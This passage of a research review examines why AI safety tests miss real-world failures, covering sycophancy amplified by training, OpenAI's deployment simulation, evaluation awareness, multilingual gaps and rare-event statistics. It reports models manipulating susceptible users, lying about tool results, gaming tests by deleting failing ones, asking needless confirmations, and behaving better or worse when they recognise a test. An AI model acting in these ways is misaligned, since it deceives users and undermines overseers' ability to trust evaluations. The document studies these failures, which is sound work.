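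The programming result is the least surprising, since a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will learn to pass easy tests. The reading results are stronger evidence about preference tuning, especially the one based on Chatbot Arena votes, because developers use such votes.

These results also cast doubt on expert spot checks. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can be misled in the same way as everyone else. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something about GPT-4o was off, but flattery is easier to notice than a subtle error in a long argument.

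### When training increases agreement

A reward model can sometimes favour flattery without making the chatbot more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees with probability $p$ before training. After ideal training with penalty $\beta$, it agrees with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\,A}{p\,A + (1-p)\,C}$$

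where $A$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $C$ is the same average over the corrections. Agreement increases whenever $A$ is larger than $C$. With light training, this roughly means that agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy training, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

For example, suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is charming and scores 3. The average agreeing answer scores 0.3, well below a correction. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, light training (a penalty of 2) lowers that to 45 per cent, while heavy training (a penalty of 0.5) raises it to 85 per cent. The same reward model can therefore make the chatbot less sycophantic or much more so, depending on how heavily it is trained. If the model starts out agreeing only 1 per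 cent of the time, heavy training raises that to about 5 per cent, so a base model that is already sure of its answer has some protection.

This may help explain the mixed effects of Claude 2's reward model, which increased some kinds of sycophancy during reinforcement learning but not when it only picked the best of several answers. The starting models also differed, so the comparison isn't clean.

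Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that reward models favoured agreement on some of the prompts in standard data sets, and that this bias changed the model's behaviour in every setting they tried. But Yang and colleagues had found no consistent increase in sycophancy from preference tuning. Part of the disagreement may come from tests that count unstable answers as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that later training changes how firmly a model holds its answers far more than it changes how strongly a user's claim moves it.

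### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from users simulated by another language model (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, they trained the chatbot towards the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth.

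They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

- **Therapy.** A user wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drug use or theft. The chatbot learned to give it.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** A user was unsure about trying something risky and would rate the chatbot well after enjoying it. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.
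- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user rewarded them. Because this is unrealistic, the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users susceptible. Notes about each user described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice.

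In another version, half the users were susceptible, but a favourite colour replaced the word "gullible" as the only clue to which ones. The model still learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

Williams and colleagues then ran three standard tests on the trained models. Two came from the 2023 Anthropic study and measured sycophancy, one in answers to factual questions and the other in feedback on users' work. The third checked whether a model completes sentences with toxic text. Even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour, the models often scored the same as before training. The therapy model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

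Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But it made the models look less harmful on the tests, so the tests became more misleading. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot switched from lying to nudging people not to book, which is harder to detect.

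The result fits the second explanation only in part. User approval caused the behaviour, but the standard tests did not score the models on approval. They missed the behaviour because their prompts contained nothing to trigger it. An A/B test would have had a different weakness. It would have included some susceptible users, but those users were the ones giving good ratings. If 98 per cent of users see no change and 2 per cent are more pleased, the average rating rises slightly.

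### Leaderboards based on votes

Public leaderboards that compare companies' models have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Wen and colleagues note that companies use such votes to train, evaluate and advertise their models.

The votes are informative, but voters also reward presentation. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on the votes made wrong answers more convincing without making the model noticeably more accurate. Meta had likewise found in its analysis of Arena votes that voters favoured agreeable answers even when the user was wrong. A high score may therefore partly reflect a persuasive or agreeable style.

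Companies could also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a lead of that size means winning about 64 per cent of votes. Experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several variants could help even when the models were identical.

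Picking the best of ten models by votes works much like picking the best of ten answers with a reward model. The gain is partly luck, and the more variants a company tries, the more it also selects for whatever voters wrongly like. This is a reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard, though not the whole ranking.

### Objections

The main experiments don't show how often current chatbots mislead people. They used much smaller models. Gao and colleagues had no human judges, Williams and colleagues had no real users, and Wen and colleagues gave people only minutes to check difficult work. Frontier models also make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. If people accept 65 per cent of a model's wrong answers but only 5 per cent of its answers are wrong, about 3 per cent of all its answers are accepted errors.

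They do show that the mechanism works, and the evidence isn't limited to small models. Meta's version 12 had 70 billion parameters and served real users, and the company's heart-emoji experiment also changed behaviour in a live product. When Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. This is weak evidence that size alone neither cures the problem nor makes it worse, since they compared only two sizes.

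Jailbreaks are harder to fit into this explanation. Developers measure resistance to jailbreaks by counting harmful answers, not by asking for the attacker's approval, so a successful attack makes the score worse. A weaker version of the argument does apply. Qi and colleagues found that safety training and standard refusal tests both concentrate on the opening of a reply, so they miss the same failures, though approval isn't the cause.

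This explanation also fits privacy leakage poorly, because training did not reward ChatGPT for reciting strangers' addresses. It partly explains hallucination, because right-or-wrong grading can reward a confident guess in both training and testing. It therefore applies mainly to sycophancy and persuasive errors.

A developer can also avoid the problem by using a test that does not depend on approval. Wen and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had answer keys. OpenAI had answer keys for o3 too, and used them to find its higher hallucination rate before release, so shared rewards can't explain that launch. Sycophancy tests that did not ask users what they liked had also existed since 2022. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes faults that no available measurement could detect from faults that a developer misses because it has not used a suitable one. GPT-4o's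 flattery seems to belong to the second group, because OpenAI relied on approval when other measures were available.

This objection is strongest for questions with known answers, but much of what people bring to a chatbot has none, including most quarrels, career decisions and requests for comfort. In these cases, developers can still measure how a conversation affects someone instead of whether the person enjoyed it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured changes in participants' beliefs and in decisions with real stakes about public policy, finance and health, in the United States, Britain and India. Such experiments take far more work than counting thumbs-up, and a developer would have to repeat them whenever training changed the model's behaviour.

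## Third explanation: the tests did not resemble real use

Microsoft's Kevin Scott gave a short version of the third explanation when he said that nobody could have discovered Bing's strange behaviour in a lab. Safety testers mostly use prompts that they or a language model wrote for testing, or real prompts that they picked because earlier models had handled them badly. Such prompts can show that a model is able to fail but, according to this explanation, are a poor guide to how often it will fail with ordinary users. Newer models can also distinguish many of these prompts from real requests, and may behave differently when they do.

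A test made of difficult prompts can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose, for example, that ten of every 100,000 real requests resemble the prompts in a developer's test.

| Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures on other requests | Failures per 100,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 0.01% | 13 |
| New | 20% | 0.05% | 52 |

The new model does better on the test but fails four times as often in use, because nearly all its failures come from requests the test leaves out. The developer still needs the difficult prompts, since one usable answer about a nerve agent could do more harm than fifty rude replies. But the developer can't use those prompts to estimate how many rude replies to expect.

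### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried an alternative and published the results, including the bad ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take real conversations with an older ChatGPT model and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
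2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast, and the company can use them when it decides whether to release the model.
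5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Checking the forecast after release is unusual. A developer that reports a benchmark score makes no prediction about its users, so nothing that happens after release can prove the score wrong.

The simulation covers one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new model's replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, although some models give in to a mistaken user only after many turns.

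The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding tool. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate and self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

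Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were made without knowledge of the outcome. OpenAI registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The published results use the second set.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers first compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They measured how well each predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

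Those percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the difficult prompts seven. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change between releases, which the researchers counted as an error each time. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at nine out of ten against seven out of ten. Over all 27 cases, including those where the real rate hardly moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

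The simulation also produces actual rates. The table gives eight of the 20 for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
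| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is in the first row. Lying about tools tripled between the two models, and OpenAI could have learned this from the simulation before launch. The method's worst result, in the last row, is for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a steep fall, but the real rate tripled.

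Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because common faults tend to stay common and rare ones rare. Assuming that nothing will change should therefore also give a high correlation.

Williams and colleagues had set themselves that harder comparison in advance. They scored each forecast with a standard measure of surprise. If $p$ is the forecast rate and $q$ the real one, the loss is

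$$L(p) = -\big[\,q \ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. For GPT-5.4 the simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the study found no overall gain. Common misbehaviour counts for most in this average, and three categories largely decided the result. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking. The other 17 almost cancelled out.

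The simulation was more useful when a category's rate had changed a lot. It beat the assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, but finding large changes is the main reason to test a new model.

### Why real prompts were not enough

To find the source of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. This should have removed the errors if they arose only because people talk to GPT-5.4 about different things than they did to GPT-5.2, but the largest ones remained. Most of the error therefore came from differences between the simulated product and the live one, probably because the researchers generated replies through a different software system. With a perfect copy of the product,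 the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with the actual 21-fold error for calculator hacking. OpenAI has since changed the system.

These prompts were real, but a mismatch in the software still made one forecast wrong by a factor of 21. This suggests that realistic prompts alone will not fix testing.

Use also changes while a single model is deployed, so a forecast made from last month's traffic can be wrong even if the simulation is perfect. In a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. OpenAI now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

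Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their next step may be to delete a file or query a live database. Letting an unreleased model take such steps could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has a second language model make up what each tool would have returned. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions from its own staff, then showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. When the simulator had little information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. However, the simulator and the judge both used GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes that another model would notice.

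### Which of the four failures it covers

The list of 20 categories has no entry for sycophancy or privacy. The two closest to sycophancy are encouraging harmful emotional reliance and mirroring or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, neither of which would include praising a bad business plan.

The categories only partly cover hallucination. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's written reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true. The usual kind of hallucination, such as an invented court case that the model gives no sign of doubting, would not count. Another category, concealing uncertainty, covers answers that present doubtful information as certain.

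In all four of these neighbouring categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was worse than assuming no change. The simulation predicted slightly less emotional reliance, but the rate went up two and a half times. It predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose by a fifth. It also predicted that concealed uncertainty would rise by more than a third, but the rate barely changed. These results come from one release, and the same software mismatch may have caused the errors. Still, the study's better results are for other kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show that deployment simulation can predict flattery or false citations.

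Replaying conversations might still have caught the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Suppose that 1 per cent of the old model's replies and 5 per cent of the new model's were blatantly flattering. Replaying 1,000 conversations would then have produced about 50 such replies instead of ten, a difference that would have been hard to miss if anyone had decided to count them. OpenAI could have written a grader for sycophancy, or an open-ended search for new misbehaviour might have picked it up. The only success of such a search so far is with calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before anyone was tracking it. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. They call this limited evidence because the behaviour was fairly common.

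The method looks less promising for privacy. OpenAI removed identifying information from the conversations before using them, which took out many of the details a chatbot might pass to the wrong person. Replaying chats also can't reveal a fault in the website. Jailbreaks occur in ordinary traffic, and the disallowed-content categories would include the successful ones, but the sample contains few people who would spend seven hours on an attack.

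### Public chat logs as test material

Only the developer has its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

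The researchers had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the rates of misbehaviour in these replies were within a factor of about three of the real ones, but the range covering 95 per cent of the predictions extended to an 11-fold error. The researchers also used the public data to predict which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave more in a given way, and were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

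Much of WildChat is very simple. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3 per cent were just a greeting. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and long tasks than for the rest. An outside researcher could use WildChat to check how a new chatbot handles ordinary questions, but would learn little from it about a coding agent.

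One result counts against this explanation. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates whole conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these models in the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs. We would not expect such close agreement if artificial tests had little to do with ordinary behaviour.

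Sheahan and Carroll can't tell why the ranking from ordinary chats resembled Petri's. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also appears in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as hallucination and misplaced refusals. The judge was also an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's models, though a different OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking. Whatever the reason, an artificial test may rank models correctly and still be useless for estimating how often any of them will fail.

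### Tests that models can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave a second copy of the model a complete transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. More broadly, they counted any reasoning about how someone might be grading or overseeing the model.

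| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Second copy calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.8–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones, so the simulation works in this respect.

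Some of the tests were easy to recognize, including a mathematics competition and a set of programming exercises. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on clues such as exam-style wording or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution". Many of the real conversations it wrongly labelled as tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with school assignments.

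Models have quickly become better at recognizing tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues mixed transcripts of tests and real use and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

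The figures from late 2026 are higher again, although they measure different things. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.

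A model that behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested could pass nearly every test in the table above and still behave badly in about 95 per cent of real conversations. Detection rates alone can't show whether any current model does this.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see if it behaves differently. Even Anthropic's 43 per cent figure doesn't answer this question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness altered the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

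*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were acting as agents on long tasks and had to decide what to do when they came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it.

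Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change the results, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed them a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often guessed the wrong purpose in their reasoning. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might work around a warning that it would have obeyed for a real user.

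A small experiment on one of Anthropic's models had the opposite result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task set up to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, this comparison uses one task, and the author calls the work tentative. But the author also found that Fable 5.2 looked unusually honest on tasks built as traps, while on other tasks it seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as Opus 5.5. This would be expected if the model had learned to spot traps.

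In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discusses an experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that are associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing these patterns might have made the model less careful in general, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of awareness. OpenAI nevertheless counts Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3 as cases where awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

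Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every score. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use directly.

### Whether awareness explains any of the past failures

There is little sign that awareness of being tested explains the four failures in ordinary chatbots. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for GPT-4o to recognise in April 2025, and its test of o3 found the higher hallucination rate whether or not the model recognised it as a test. If GPT-4 and Claude had behaved better in 2023 because they recognised tests, they should have refused disguised requests as well as plain ones. Awareness isn't needed to explain why ChatGPT recited its training data either. Simpler causes are enough to explain all four failures, although awareness can't be ruled out because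 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o didn't write out their reasoning for anyone to check.

The broader complaint, that tests use the wrong prompts, explains some cases better. Testing on real posts from X would probably have exposed the problem with Grok's new instructions, and longer test chats written the way the public writes might have shown Microsoft how Bing would go wrong. The standard tests also left out people like the few susceptible users in the simulated therapy experiments, but a large sample of real conversations would include them.

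But the third explanation fits the GPT-4o update badly, because the A/B test resembled ordinary use as closely as any test could. Conversations from internal testing even gave a better warning about Meta's over-optimised version 12 than conversations with real users did.

More realistic tests would have been worse at finding the leak of ChatGPT's training data, which ordinary use had not exposed. The same is true of most jailbreaks, which depend on prompts that ordinary users never write.

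Evaluation awareness matters more for newer models. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can deceive and can recognise tests could seem harmless in testing and then act differently in use. It wants outside testers to have access to models' internal activity so they can look for awareness that the models don't put into words. Deployment simulation may help, because its prompts are hard to distinguish from real ones. But most of its categories for dishonesty depend on reading the model's reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may learn to hide their intentions there.

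### Gaps in setting and language

Real use also varies widely. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection and some from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. Agents seriously oversold their success in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 public sessions, for instance by announcing that they had converted a set of tests after deleting one that failed. The rate was 0.1 per cent in 3,627 sessions at Transluce. The mix of models may account for some of this difference, but a developer that tested only on its own staff's sessions could easily underestimate how often its customers will see such behaviour.

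OpenAI now argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content. After incidents with a model built for very long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and wrote difficult tests based on what had gone wrong. Models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in real use. Adversarial prompts can evidently be informative when they are based on real failures.

Language is an older gap, since developers do most of their safety testing in English. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers got past GPT-4's refusals in the large majority of attempts by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. Later benchmarks showed similar weaknesses. On one of them, XSafety, which covered ten languages, models consistently gave more unsafe answers outside English. These studies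 mostly measured refusals or toxic content, so they would not catch a wrong answer to an innocent question.

Gabriel and colleagues tested that directly in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. They wrote 12 medical questions in English and matched them with 12 in Hausa. In one, a tuberculosis patient feels well after two months and wants to stop a six-month treatment. Two Hausa speakers graded the answers against Nigerian medical guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

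| Models | Average score, English | Average score, Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models that run on a local computer | 1.57 | −0.03 |
| One frontier model, from Google's Gemini family | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The study has only 128 answers. If the five small models each answered all 24 questions, they account for 120 of these, leaving only eight for the Gemini model, some of whose requests failed. The graders also disagreed about what counted as harmful, so the share of harmful Hausa answers from the small models is either 38 or 25 per cent, depending on how one settles those disagreements. The collapse of the small models is large enough that the finding holds despite these problems, but the finding that a frontier model copes well in Hausa is much less certain.

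Some newer tests are based on how people talk to chatbots. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which checks whether a chatbot admits to being an AI when asked. It draws on the ways real users ask that question, in five languages and in both speech and text.

Replaying real traffic includes whatever languages people use, but an average error rate can still hide problems in a rarely used language. Suppose one conversation in 200 is in Hausa, and a new model's rate of serious errors in Hausa rises from 1 to 20 per cent while staying at 1 per cent in every other language. The overall rate rises from 1 to about 1.1 per cent, a change that most developers would ignore. They would have to measure Hausa separately to see the problem.

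## Fourth explanation: no finite set of tests can find every failure

According to the fourth explanation, some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find, and others appear only when a determined attacker looks for them. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a developer that replays a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, even with perfectly realistic prompts. The public will therefore always find some failures first, however careful the developer is. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that so many people use these models that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

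### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

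| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more trials than setting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a developer would need about 10 million trials to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

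The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related replies can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. For example, a test might consist of 100 questions, each worded in 20 ways. If all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, the test counts as only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.15 per cent.

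Engineers in other fields encountered this problem earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

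Chatbots are much easier to test than aircraft or cars, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and most replies take seconds. If a reply and its automatic grading cost two cents, 300,000 trials would cost $6,000. The statistics therefore don't explain why a developer would miss a common failure. If one reply in 20 is blatantly flattering, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The argument is stronger when each trial is a long coding session or must be graded by an expert, or when even a very low failure rate matters.

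Even very low failure rates matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. One customer could safely ignore such a fault. But if 500 million people used a chatbot and each ran into a particular fault once in 5,000 years on average, about 270 people would run into it every day.

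### Making rare failures cheaper to find

Random sampling is inefficient for finding rare failures, and several research groups have found better methods. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

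Sampling that many answers to every request is expensive, so they used a method called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. If $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are the sampled answers and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

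$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 will be harmful. If the real model is a thousand times less likely to give each of those answers, each counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate for the real model is then $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or 1 in 10,000, although 500 answers from the real model would probably have included no failures.

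In the experiments, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, and also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. But rewording a request, with no attempt to attack the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when the next user words the request differently.

Kim and colleagues searched for the questions most likely to cause failures. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems and found that a few details caused most of the errors. In one problem, 82 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Concentrating tests on such details cut the number of trials needed by up to 156-fold. However, the method needs examples of failures to identify these details,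 and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem in which failures were too rare to measure within their budget.

Red teaming also concentrates on likely failures, but finding a failure does not show how often it will happen, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method estimates probabilities with as few as 200 trials, but only for prompts built artificially from another model's vocabulary, so they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

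These methods weaken the affordability argument when a developer already knows which failures to look for. They help much less with unknown failures, because each method needs a rule for recognising the failure it counts.

### Forecasting failures before they appear

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at a scale that a developer had not tested. An ordinary test records whether a request got a harmful reply. They instead measured the request's elicitation probability, which is how often it would get a harmful reply if someone sent it repeatedly. A model might refuse all of a thousand test requests even though one of them would succeed once in 10,000 attempts. A larger set of requests will probably include some with a much higher chance of success.

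The forecast uses the ten requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers converted each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will often follow a straight line:

$$\ln \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here, one request in $n$ has a score above $\psi$, and the developer estimates $a$ and $b$ from the test. Extending the line predicts how dangerous the worst request will be in a larger set. This extrapolation is equivalent to assuming that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

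The table gives an invented example in which that factor is two thirds. The developer has measured the first two rows and extrapolates the rest.

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request succeeds on one attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
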